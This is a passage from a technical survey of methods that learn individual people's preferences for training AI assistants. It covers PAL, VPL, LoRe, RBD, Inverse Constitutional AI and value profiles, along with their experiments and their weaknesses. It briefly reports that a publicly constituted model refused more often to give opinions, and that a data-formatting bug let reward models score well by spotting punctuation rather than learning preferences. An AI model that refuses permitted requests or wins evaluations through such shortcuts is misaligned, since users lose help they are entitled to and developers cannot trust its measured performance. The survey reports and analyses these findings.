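For a new person, the developer keeps the network and prototypes fixed and fits only the $K$ weights. With two prototypes, this means fitting a single number, because the first weight determines the second. A few choices can therefore give a rough estimate of someone's weights, but not a precise one. If a person who chooses the short answer 60 per cent of the time makes ten choices, the measured share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. This is enough to distinguish them from someone at 20 per cent, but not from someone at 75 per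 cent.

### How many comparisons each person needs

Chen and colleagues prove a bound for a simplified variant A in which $f$ is linear. Suppose $N$ people make $m$ comparisons each, and the answers have $D$ features. The trained model's expected error exceeds that of the best model of the same kind by at most an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + KD + KN}{Nm}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The terms $D^2$ and $KD$ are the cost of learning the shared parts, which everyone's comparisons help to pay. The term $KN$ is the cost of learning the weights. Once the number of people is at least of order $D^2$, the bound simplifies to $\sqrt{K/m}$. The comparisons needed from each person then grow with the number of prototypes. In an earlier result for ideal points without prototypes, they grew with the number of features.

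The condition on the number of people is hard to meet. With 4,096 features, $D^2$ is about 16.8 million. For the 3,603 raters in Community Alignment, the $D^2$ term alone corresponds to roughly 4,700 comparisons per person, while the actual median is 67. PAL may do well with far less data, since the theorem only gives an upper limit on the error. But the theorem cannot explain good results from small datasets, such as the one from ten raters in the summary experiment.

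For new people, the bound has two parts:

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}.$$

The first part reflects how well the shared network and prototypes carry over to someone new. It shrinks only when the developer recruits more people, even if each person makes many comparisons. The second part is the error in fitting the newcomer's weights, and it again depends on $K$. The theorem also assumes that newcomers come from the same population as the original raters and that the compared items are spread evenly over a sphere. Real answers are not spread evenly in this way.

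### Tests with constructed differences

Chen and colleagues first simulated 100 people of three types. With one prototype, PAL placed it near the centre of the three types and predicted 72.2 per cent of choices. With two, it placed one near one of the types and the other between the remaining two types, and accuracy rose to 84.0 per cent. With three, it found all three types and predicted 91.3 per cent of choices.

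The summary experiment used the Reddit posts and machine-written summaries from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, but replaced the raters' real preferences with artificial ones based on length. Most of the ten known raters always prefer the longer summary, and the rest always prefer the shorter one. For the test on new people, Chen and colleagues took 31 other raters, randomly assigned 70 per cent of them to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones, and relabelled their choices to match. The table compares PAL with ordinary DPO and with P-DPO, an earlier personalised version of DPO that learns a separate representation of each known rater.

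| Method | Known raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one preference for everyone | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL, variant A, two prototypes | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL, variant B, two prototypes | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL predicted new raters' choices much better than P-DPO, but it had ten choices from each new rater, while P-DPO treated them all alike. The result shows that ten choices are useful, but doesn't show that PAL uses them better than another personalised method would. The comparison with variant B limited to one prototype is more informative. That version predicted only 60.0 per cent of known raters' choices, so the second prototype and the raters' weights account for most of the accuracy.

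Giving variant B 100 choices from each new rater instead of ten raised its accuracy only to 92.0 per cent, which is unsurprising because everyone belongs to one of two opposite types and PAL has a single number to learn. Variant A also gained little from more choices, reaching 74.4 per cent, so a shortage of data about new people does not explain its weakness with them. Chen and colleagues recommend variant B as the default and say that variant A may need more engineering work.

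They also built the differences into a second dataset, Pick-a-Filter, because raters in the original image dataset, Pick-a-Pic, rarely disagreed. They divided its users into two groups and tinted images so that one group appeared to prefer cold, blue tones and the other warm, red ones. In each altered pair, they either gave the chosen image the group's favoured tint or gave the rejected image the opposite tint. When they altered every pair, PAL predicted 95.2 per cent of choices and a single reward predicted 75.4 per cent. But anyone who knew a person's group could have predicted all of these choices from the tint. Like the summary data, Pick-a-Filter shows that PAL can find two sharply opposed tastes when they exist, but not how often real people differ this way.

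### People outside the range of the prototypes

PAL's weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so every ideal point lies somewhere between the prototypes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to people who fall outside this range. In the 80/20 example, PAL would have to give the short answer a lead of 4.60 points to match someone who chooses it 99 per cent of the time. If the prototypes have leads of 2.20 and −1.39 points, the largest lead PAL can give is 2.20, and it will predict 90 per cent however many choices the person makes.

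This error is harmless if the developer only wants to know which answer the person prefers. A missing direction matters more. If every prototype favours polite answers to some degree, no combination of them can represent a person who prefers blunt ones, and the model will mispredict that person's choices when they depend on politeness. This is most likely to happen to people with unusual tastes, and the developer may have recruited few raters like them.

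The restriction to prototypes does, though, keep a newcomer's estimate within a range that the developer has already seen. Without it, if a newcomer chose the short answer ten times out of ten, the best fit would be an infinitely large lead for the short answer. Chen and colleagues suggest learning new prototypes continually as people arrive, but leave this to future work.

### Inferring a person's taste with an encoder

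PAL runs a small training procedure for each new person. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replace it with an encoder, a network that reads a few of the person's choices and immediately outputs an estimate of their taste. The estimate takes the form of a probability distribution over a latent variable $z$, a list of numbers that the reward model receives along with the answer. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

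$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,z) - r(x,y_2,z)\big).$$

Variational Preference Learning (VPL) trains the encoder and the reward model together. It takes a set $C_i$ of person $i$'s choices and another choice $c$ by the same person, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C_i)}\big[\log P(c \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid C_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

averaged over people. Here $q(z \mid C_i)$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(z)$ is a fixed starting distribution, the same for everyone. The first term favours values of $z$ that help to predict the person's other choice. The second penalises the encoder for moving away from the starting distribution, so it pays to do so only when the choices contain useful information.

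The spread of the distribution indicates how much the encoder still has to learn about someone. Poddar and colleagues use it to pick the questions whose answers should reveal the most about $z$. In simulated robot tasks, picking questions this way achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

They also found that rewards for different values of $z$ were on very different scales, which made it hard to train one policy for all of them. To fix this, they replace an answer's raw reward with the average probability that this person would choose it over other answers, which always lies between 0 and 1. This is essentially a Borda count for one person, so, like any Borda count, it depends on which other answers are in the comparison.

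In the first language test, two simulated people ranked four kinds of pet. They agreed on the best and the worst but not on the middle two. VPL predicted every choice correctly. A single reward predicted 94.9 per cent of choices correctly overall, but only 63.3 per cent on the pairs that the two people ranked differently.

For a harder test, Poddar and colleagues simulated people using UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored on four attributes. Each simulated person always chose the answer that scored higher on one attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty.

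| Simulated people and language model | Single reward | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Two people, Llama 2 | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Four people, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The single reward's poor results are largely due to the experiment's design. The team removed pairs on which everyone agreed, so the two people disagreed about every remaining pair, and no single reward could satisfy both. VPL's gain was much smaller with four people, whose preferences overlapped. As with MiCRo, the hidden differences were attributes that a designer had named.

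VPL coped fairly well with careless answers. It still beat the single reward when the team reversed a quarter of the choices the encoder read, and did no worse when they reversed half, which removes all information about the person. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to construct their datasets because realistic ones did not exist at scale. They also assume in their language tests that each new person answers a few questions from a fixed list, so an ordinary user would have to complete a short survey before VPL could adapt to them.

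### A simpler shared basis

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, applies the low-rank formula almost directly. Bose and colleagues take 4,096 features from an existing reward model, which they leave unchanged, and learn a matrix $A$ that turns them into $B$ shared rewards:

$$r_i(x,y) = w_i^{\top} A\,e(x,y), \qquad w_{i,b} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{i,b} = 1,$$

where $e(x,y)$ is the list of features. Training averages the prediction error over each person's comparisons before adding people together, so a rater who makes 500 choices has no more influence on the shared rewards than one who makes fifty. For a new person, LoRe keeps $A$ fixed and fits only the weights. The developer picks $B$ by testing several values, from 2 to 50, on validation data. Since the weights obey the same restrictions as in PAL, LoRe cannot represent people outside the range of its shared rewards either.

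LoRe has fewer trained parameters than the other methods because it has no extra neural network. The counts in the table come from Bose and colleagues' formulas, assuming eight prototypes or shared rewards.

| Method | 1,000 people | 1 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | 4.1 million | 4.1 billion |
| PAL | 2.4 million | 10.4 million |
| VPL | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| LoRe | 41,000 | 8.0 million |

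VPL trains the fewest parameters for a million people because everyone shares the same encoder. However, the developer has to store each person's choices or the values of $z$ inferred from them.

Bose and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets. The first, PersonalLLM, contains answers that ten existing reward models scored. Each simulated person's reward was a weighted average of the ten scores. The second was the Reddit summaries again, this time with the raters' real choices. The third was PRISM, with fewer than four comparisons per person on average. The table shows accuracy for known people, then for new ones.

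| Dataset | Single reward | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied people | 86.3 / 86.4 | 86.4 / 86.5 | 85.0 / 86.5 | 94.3 / 93.3 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 choices per known rater | 63.2 / 64.3 | 63.4 / 62.7 | 64.4 / 63.8 | 66.2 / 66.7 |
| PRISM | 64.0 / 61.0 | 64.6 / 58.2 | 70.8 / 59.0 | 71.0 / 71.0 |

PersonalLLM suits LoRe unusually well because its simulated people follow LoRe's formula. But it is a weak test of whether people are mixtures. In the most varied setting, nearly all of a person's weight falls on one of the ten reward models, so sorting these people into ten groups would describe them almost as well as mixtures do. Even in the setting that Bose and colleagues call "near uniform", a typical person puts most of their weight on one or two models.

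The Reddit results check PAL's test with constructed tastes against real choices. On these, PAL was about as accurate as a single reward, and LoRe was only two to three points more accurate. The raters followed a strict rubric, so they may have disagreed little. The experiments also used different features and much less data per known rater, so the change from constructed to real tastes may not explain the whole drop.

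The PRISM result is surprising because LoRe gained ten points on new people from about four choices each, while VPL and PAL did worse than a single reward. These results need caution because LoRe's released code contains an error, described in the section on testing inferred differences. Bose and colleagues also ran PAL and VPL with those methods' original settings, which may not suit such sparse data.

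Once a developer has estimated each person's weights, they can apply the methods for training on several named rewards. For example, they can train one policy for each shared reward and blend the policies using each person's weights, as Rewarded Soups does for named qualities. People never have to state their weights, which removes a difficulty of the top-down methods.

### Reading choices without fitting weights

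A language model can often pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, May 2026) studies whether a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can learn a person's preferences this way. Sun, Xu and Wei prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can remain wrong about some people even with unlimited examples of their choices.

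The transformer averages the person's choices, weighted by the features of the answers, and applies a fixed linear rule to the result. But average choices do not rise in proportion to the strength of a preference. If choices count as 1 or −1, a one-point difference in reward gives an average of 0.46 and a four-point difference gives 0.96, so no single linear rule can correct this mismatch for everyone.

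Sun and colleagues address this by recording how long people take to choose. In the psychological model they use, people decide faster when their preference is stronger, and the difference in reward equals half the average choice divided by the average response time. For the one-point difference, the average choice is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23 in the model's units, so the formula gives $0.46 / (2 \times 0.23) = 1$. In a simulation with GPT-2, adding response times raised accuracy from 69.4 to 87.5 per cent for a kind of person absent from training, but lowered it from 92.5 to 90.5 per cent for kinds included in it.

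The paper overstates its result when it calls adaptation from choices alone "fundamentally impossible", because the proof concerns one simple architecture. Under the same Bradley-Terry assumptions, fitting a person's weights directly would recover them from enough varied choices. Response times may also be hard to interpret for chat answers, because long answers take longer to read. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reliable times can be difficult to collect.

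### Named qualities with learned weights

A developer can also combine the two approaches by naming the qualities and learning each person's weights from their choices. Sun and colleagues' experiment with real people works roughly like this, although it concerns food. Forty-two participants rated foods from −10 to 10. They then chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one food from the chosen pair at random.

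The researchers described each option by five features, built from the participant's ratings of the two foods and second-order terms such as the squares of those ratings. The features allow for different attitudes to risk. Suppose one option contains two foods rated 5 and the other contains foods rated 9 and 1. Both average 5, but the squares add up to 50 for the first and 82 for the second. Other things being equal, someone with a negative weight on the squares prefers the safe option, and someone with a positive weight prefers the gamble.

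GPT-2 read 16 earlier choices and predicted the next one. For participants unlike those in training, it was right 63.1 per cent of the time without response times and 70.5 per cent of the time when it was also given them. GPT-2 did not output any weights, but a developer could fit the five weights directly and show them to the person.

In this system, the researchers decided top-down what could vary and how many dimensions there were. The participants' choices determined where people stood on those dimensions, except that the researchers also pooled a few participants and treated them as one new type of person. The question of how much each person should count did not arise, because the system only predicts choices and does not train a policy that several people share.

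For a chat assistant, the developer could use reward models that score named qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Suppose a detailed answer scores two points higher than a short one on verbosity and the same on everything else. Someone who chooses the short answer 90 per cent of the time has a weight of −1.10 on verbosity, and someone who chooses it 20 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.69. PAL and LoRe do not allow negative weights, so a developer using either would have to add brevity as a separate quality.

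Learned weights like these are easier to explain than weights on unnamed functions, and a user who disagrees with one could change it. They can still mislead when two qualities nearly always go together, as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer2. Quite different weights then predict the person's choices almost equally well, so it is hard to tell which of the two qualities matters to them. Learning the weights also cannot make up for a quality that the developer left off the list.

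Naming the qualities also lets a developer personalise some and not others. The developer could learn each person's weight on verbosity while keeping the weight on harmlessness, or a limit on harm, the same for everyone. This is harder with inferred functions, because each may combine harmlessness with matters of taste, so adjusting a person's weights to suit their taste could also change the weight on harmlessness.

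## Finding the criteria in words

Some bottom-up methods use people's choices to describe their preferences in text instead of numbers. People can read, dispute and edit the resulting principles or descriptions.

### From choices to principles

In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a developer writes a list of principles (a "constitution") and a language model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues reversed this process in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024). They start with the judgements and look for a short list of principles from which a language model can reproduce them. Their algorithm has five steps:

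1. A language model reads a pair of answers and the choice a person made, then proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm repeats this for every pair.
2. It clusters principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each cluster, picked at random.
4. For each remaining principle and each pair, a language model decides which answer the principle favours, or that the principle is not relevant. The algorithm counts how often the result matches the person's choice.
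5. It drops principles that do not help to reproduce the choices or that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions and keeps the best few, usually five.

The table shows how often a language model agreed with the original choices, with and without the principles in its prompt. AlpacaEval is a public set of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. The researchers drew the principles from 65 of these pairs and tested them on another 65. In the other rows, they tested the principles on the same pairs they had drawn them from.

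| Choices to reproduce | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|
| Invented rules, such as preferring cats to dogs | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| AlpacaEval, majority choices | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, every choice reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| PRISM, group A (30 pairs) | 58.3% | 77.2% |
| PRISM, group B (80 pairs) | 57.1% | 61.5% |

High agreement alone is weak evidence about the principles. On the ordinary AlpacaEval choices, the model did slightly better without them, because its own judgements already matched most of the raters' choices. The gain on the reversed choices is more impressive, but simply reversing the model's own judgements would have produced 72.3 per cent agreement. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few principles that contradict a model's usual judgements can make it go against those judgements even on pairs that the principles do not cover.

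Testing the principles matters more than proposing them. When the researchers skipped steps 4 and 5 and picked principles at random, agreement on the reversed choices fell from 66.4 to 40.8 per cent, worse than guessing. A language model can evidently produce many explanations that fit one choice but not others.

The two PRISM groups are people born in different regions. Group A ranked the model Mistral-7B unusually high, and its principles tended to ask for concise answers. Group B ranked Llama-2-7B unusually low, and its principles often asked for more detail. The researchers used only pairs in which group A chose Mistral's answer or group B rejected Llama's. A principle could fit these pairs just by describing how one model's answers differ from other models'. To find out whether group A cares more about concision than other people do, one would also need the pairs in which it rejected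 Mistral's answer.

The algorithm has the same problem as the pooled reward if it runs on everyone's choices together. In the 80/20 example, "choose the shorter answer" matches 76 per cent of choices and "choose the more detailed answer" matches 24 per cent, so step 5 would discard the principle that describes the twenty. A developer could avoid this with little extra work by comparing the results of step 4 with each person's choices separately, because which answer a principle favours does not depend on the rater.

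Findeis and colleagues also tried principles for individuals, using two people who had made 12 and 9 choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Averaged over repeated runs, each person's own principles improved agreement by only about one choice for the first person and half a choice for the second. This illustrates the idea but provides very little evidence that it works.

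### Describing a person's values

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes individuals rather than datasets. A language model called the encoder reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, a description of the values that might explain those ratings. A second model, the decoder, reads the profile and a new question and predicts the person's rating. The researchers trained the decoder on half the raters and tested it on the other half.

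They measured the information in a profile by how much it reduced the decoder's prediction loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the decoder gave to the person's actual rating. If $L_0$ is the loss with no information about the rater, $L_V$ the loss with a profile and $L_E$ the loss with the raw example ratings, the share of information that the profile keeps is

$$\frac{L_0 - L_V}{L_0 - L_E}.$$

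For example, if the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with the examples and 0.86 with the profile, the profile keeps 70 per cent of the reduction in loss that the examples give.

The best profiles, written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, kept more than 70 per cent on all four of the larger datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. The "raters" in the moral judgements dataset were values, rights and duties, not people. Demographic labels added little on most datasets, but on OpinionQA political affiliation made them more informative than the profiles. Combining labels and profiles generally predicted best.

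Raw examples contain the most information, so a developer who cares only about accuracy has no reason to summarise them. Summarising loses some of that information but produces a description that the person can check.

Profiles can also define groups. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues took 100 profiles as candidates and searched for the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings when each rater was matched with the closest one. Unlike a mixture of rewards, this produces a written description of each group. Dividing raters into two groups kept 60 per cent of the usable information on the toxicity data and 51 per cent on OpinionQA, and eight groups did about as well as individual profiles. Groups kept much less on the other two datasets. This suggests either that people's differences there do not reduce to a few types or that the search failed to find those types.

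On OpinionQA, the inferred groups largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the encoder was not given anyone's political leaning. On the toxicity data, the groups mixed people from different demographic categories and differed mainly in tolerance for offensive language. Defining groups by politics in advance would have worked well on OpinionQA, but demographic labels would have missed the main difference in the toxicity data.

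### Naming features after finding them

A developer can also find the features first and name them later. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns a text's numerical representation into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People or a language model can then name a feature by reading the examples that activate it most strongly.

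*What's In My Human Feedback?* applies the autoencoder to the difference between the representations of two answers, and uses logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects people's choices. In simplified form,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \beta_j z_j\Big),$$

where $z_j$ measures how far the two answers differ on feature $j$ and $\beta_j$ is the weight of that feature. In the 80/20 example, a "shorter" feature would have a positive weight for the eighty and for the pooled choices, and a negative one for the twenty.

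The method separates what a dataset can measure from what its raters prefer. For example, if no length feature appears, a developer can see before training that the answers hardly vary in length. If one does appear, its weight shows whether raters prefer longer or shorter answers. *What's In My Human Feedback?* found that a small number of readable features accounted for most of the preference signal across seven datasets. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number at five to ten in each of six datasets.

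Users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tended to vote against refusals and often in favour of toxic content. Movva and colleagues report that relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37 per cent without reducing general performance. They also improved predictions in Community Alignment by fitting separate weights for each rater, but only on subjective features. Readable features, like named qualities, therefore let a developer personalise for taste without also personalising safety.

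When the two steps are separate, the autoencoder learns its features without regard to people's choices, so the features may not matter to anyone's preferences, as Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the features may also not be reproducible, even if the autoencoder functions well.

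### Principles proposed by the public

People can also write the criteria themselves. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in an experiment announced in October 2023 and described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own.

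The researchers started with 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not meet, 275 statements remained. Polis then placed participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and divided them into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.

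To choose among the statements, Huang and colleagues calculated each one's group-aware consensus:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

This is the share of the first group that agrees with statement $s$, multiplied by the share of the second group that does, so the size of each group doesn't affect the result. The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. That put the threshold at 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85 per cent of each group agrees with it.

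Suppose the eighty and the twenty voted on "The AI should give short answers", and each group agreed with it as often as its members choose short answers. Overall agreement would be 76 per cent, but the consensus score would be only $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$. "The AI should give detailed answers" would score 0.08. The process would reject both statements, though a rule such as "The AI should let users decide how long answers are" might pass. Each opinion group can block what the other wants, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of rule by the majority. But neither group can add a principle that only its own members support, and a minority that the clustering fails to separate does not get this power to block.

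The experiment combines the two approaches. The participants proposed most of the criteria, and a statistical procedure inferred the groups. The researchers set the threshold, merged similar statements and rewrote them as training instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The researchers also decided to have one constitution for everyone.

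Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public one emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well in mathematics and language understanding. But it was two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions across the spectrum. They attribute this to the model refusing more often to give an opinion.

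Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well the model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow particular principles.

### Several explanations for the same choices

A principle can reproduce someone's choices without being the reason for them. Suppose the shorter answer is also more plainly worded in 95 of 100 pairs, and a rater picks the shorter answer 90 per cent of the time whatever its wording. "Choose the shorter answer" would match 90 of the choices, and "choose the plainer answer" would match 86. With only ten choices from this rater, the expected difference is less than half a choice, too small to tell the two explanations apart. Ten new pairs in which the shorter answer is more technical would easily distinguish them, since the first principle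 would match about nine choices and the second about one.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that quite different constitutions may fit the same data equally well, and that their method cannot show which considerations the raters used. They also warn that when several explanations fit a demographic group's choices, someone could pick a discriminatory one.

The raters' true reasons matter less when a developer is checking a dataset. In the same study, the principle of choosing an answer that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.7 per cent of choices in PRISM. Probably nobody chose an answer because it lacked brevity, but a reward model trained on the data may still learn to favour long answers, so the developer has good reason to investigate. However, a constitution with no harmful principles doesn't show that the data contain no harmful patterns, because the algorithm may never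 have proposed a principle that describes them.

Whether the reasons are true matters more when the text describes a person. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), language models wrote descriptions of people who would prefer the answers that raters had chosen, and also of people who would prefer the answers that raters had rejected. A model that can explain either choice can also explain one that a rater made by accident, and it can draw on stereotypes from its training data to do so. If someone judges it morally acceptable to refuse a vaccine, an encoder might write that the person believes strongly in individual liberty. If the person's real reason is distrust of drug companies, that profile could mispredict their views on seat belts or gun laws. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may choose arbitrarily between values that fit the ratings.

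Their test of interpretability does not remove it. They showed Gemini two profiles and two sets of predictions, and it matched them correctly in 80 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. The task was easier because they had selected profiles that led to very different predictions. More importantly, the result shows that the decoder responds to a profile's ordinary meaning, not that the profile is true of the rater. Interventions have the same limit. When Wang, Mu and colleagues changed the weights on the rewards in a mixture, the model's preferences shifted as their descriptions predicted. This confirms the descriptions of the model but does not show why people chose as they did.

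Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking such labels with people, which is fairly simple with a value profile because the person can read it. But someone might reject the description "prefers short answers" after choosing the short answer nine times out of ten. They may have been choosing plain wording that happened to be shorter, or they may want to become more patient with detail. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles, and compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they agree. An edited profile is partly top-down, but the user decides what should count, rather than the developer.

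## Testing whether the inferred differences are real

A fitting procedure returns groups, weights or profiles from any data. If 100 raters had identical tastes, their choices would still differ by chance, and a model with separate weights for each rater would fit those chance differences. A developer therefore has to check that the inferred structure predicts choices outside the training data, and that any improvement in prediction comes from knowing who is choosing.

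### What to compare a personal reward with

A personal reward model should predict someone's held-out choices better than a shared one does. Both models must use the same features and train on the same choices. Otherwise, the personal model may predict better only because it is better at learning what everyone likes.

Results on PRISM show how much the choice of shared reward matters. Eldagla and colleagues started from an existing reward model that predicted 59.0 per cent of held-out choices. After training on everyone's PRISM choices, their shared reward predicted 63.3 per cent. *PEBS* (2026) reports 64.0 per cent for a shared reward on people left out of training, and *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 63.3 per cent. These three figures are close, although they come from different test data. A personalised method that scored 63 per cent would beat the existing model by four points even if it had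 learned nothing about individuals.

A rater's personal reward should also predict that rater's choices better than another rater's reward does. To test this, the developer predicts each rater's choices with the reward of a randomly chosen other rater. If those predictions are just as accurate, the rewards reflect something common to all the raters, such as a shared taste or a flaw in the data.

This comparison is also fairer when each person has made few choices. A personal reward fitted to ten choices is noisy, so it may do worse than a shared reward fitted to thousands even if tastes really differ. Another person's reward is about equally noisy. If a personal reward does better than another person's but worse than the shared one, the differences are probably real, but the data are too sparse to make use of them.

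The table shows the accuracy that each reward would reach in the 80/20 example with plenty of data. The last column assumes 100 people who each choose the short answer 76 per cent of the time.

| Reward used to predict a rater's choices | The eighty and the twenty | Identical tastes |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own | 88% | 76% |
| Shared | 76% | 76% |
| Another rater's | 65% | 76% |

The test should use prompts that are not in the training data. A choice among four answers gives three pairs with the same winner. If two of those pairs go into training and the third into the test, a model can score well by memorizing the winner. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the pairs from one turn of a conversation on the same side of the split between training and test. In their simulated data, they held out whole prompts along with all their answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used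 a stricter test in *PersRM-R1*, evaluating a model of personal writing style on authors and genres that were both absent from training.

The test should also include prompts that several people have judged, so that a personal reward model cannot score better just by learning which topics its rater writes about.

### Splitting each person's weights in two

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) to make the comparison with a shared reward explicit. Like LoRe, it computes a few shared rewards $A\,e(x,y)$ from an existing reward model's features, but it splits person $i$'s weights into two parts:

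$$r_i(x,y) = (\bar w + \delta_i)^{\top} A\,e(x,y).$$

The weights $\bar w$ are the same for everyone, and $\delta_i$ describes how person $i$'s weights differ from them. Training penalises large values in both. Setting every $\delta_i$ to zero after training leaves a single shared reward, and the change in accuracy shows how much the personal parts contributed.

RBD's weights can be negative, unlike those of LoRe and PAL, so one person can reward what another penalises. In simulated data, this let RBD predict 89.0 per cent of choices with only one shared function. LoRe predicted 50.9 per cent with one function, about the same as guessing, and needed two to reach 88.8 per cent.

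The test on real people used 200 raters from Community Alignment, each with at least 50 usable comparisons in English. The median rater had 225 comparisons, and the test set contained 9,010 pairs. The test also used 1,029 people from PRISM, with 15,754 held-out pairs and a median of 15 per person.

On Community Alignment, RBD was three percentage points more accurate than the reward model it started from, which scored 64.0 per cent. The shared part accounted for the whole gain. Adding the personal parts changed accuracy by about −0.07 percentage points, plus or minus 0.19. That range describes variation between training runs on the same 200 people, so it does not show how much the result would vary with other people. In the separate comparison with another person's reward, the gap was approximately zero on both datasets.

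The team checked several explanations for this result. Removing the penalty on the personal parts, which might have suppressed them, made no difference. To test whether some people had made too few choices, the team looked at the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons, who showed no gain either.

RBD did not help with newcomers either. The team fitted the shared part to 140 people and then learned personal weights for the other 60. The shared reward alone predicted 66.6 per cent of the newcomers' choices. Adding personal weights lowered this to 65.4 per cent when they were learned from five choices and 66.1 per cent when they were learned from fifty. These drops are small, but personal weights did not improve accuracy at any of the four sample sizes.

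### Planting differences to check the method

A method may find no differences because there are none or because it cannot detect them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested RBD on differences they had created.

They first simulated 60 people with different preferences over ten qualities, who made 14,400 comparisons between answers from a shared pool. On one split of these data, a shared reward predicted 52.2 per cent of held-out choices, another person's reward 57.7 per cent and a person's own reward 91.1 per cent. Over four runs, a person's own reward was on average 40 percentage points more accurate than another person's.

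They then planted a preference in PRISM's real data by dividing people into two groups with exactly opposite preferences and altering the features of the answers to match. Each person had 15 comparisons.

| PRISM data | Shared reward | Personal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No planted preference | 57.3% | 54.2% |
| Planted preference | 57.3% | 87.7% |

This shows that 15 comparisons can be enough to find a strong preference. But the planted signal was half as large as the typical difference between two real answers, and everyone belonged to one of two opposed groups. Real differences may be weaker and harder to separate.

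RBD may describe a person incorrectly even when its predictions are accurate. In tests that varied how much the simulated people differed, the reward RBD inferred for a person was closer to someone else's planted preference than to that person's own about half the time.

Parameters can also make similar rewards look different. When the team split 941 people from Community Alignment into two halves and fitted a shared reward to each, the parameters pointed in quite different directions (a cosine of 0.37, where 1 means the same direction). Yet the two rewards gave similar scores, with a correlation of 0.92, and had almost the same accuracy. To check whether an inferred structure reappears in new data, a developer should therefore compare predictions.

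Eldagla and colleagues tested two datasets with features from one reward model, and they say their findings concern what RBD can recover from these data, not whether people have individual preferences. The features may have limited what RBD could recover, because they come from a model trained to score each response the same way for everyone and may contain little information about the qualities on which people disagree. Movva and colleagues did improve predictions on Community Alignment by giving each rater separate weights on readable, subjective features. An average of zero could also hide gains for a few unusual people and losses for others.

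### The formatting error in LoRe's code

RBD's results on PRISM conflict with LoRe's. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0 per cent of PRISM choices, compared with 62.5 per cent for a single reward. When Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code, they found an error in how it prepared the data.

The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list. When it converted the list to text, the rejected answer gained brackets, quotation marks and commas. A reward model could pick the chosen answer every time by looking for these marks, without learning anything about preferences. The held-out data had the same flaw, so ordinary testing did not expose it.

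After Eldagla and colleagues gave both answers the same format, held-out accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent, no better than the reward model that LoRe builds on. They also dropped 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because those 151 had no rejected answer. They fixed a second error in which the code meant to keep LoRe's shared functions close to the existing reward model had loaded numbers from an unrelated layer of the network.

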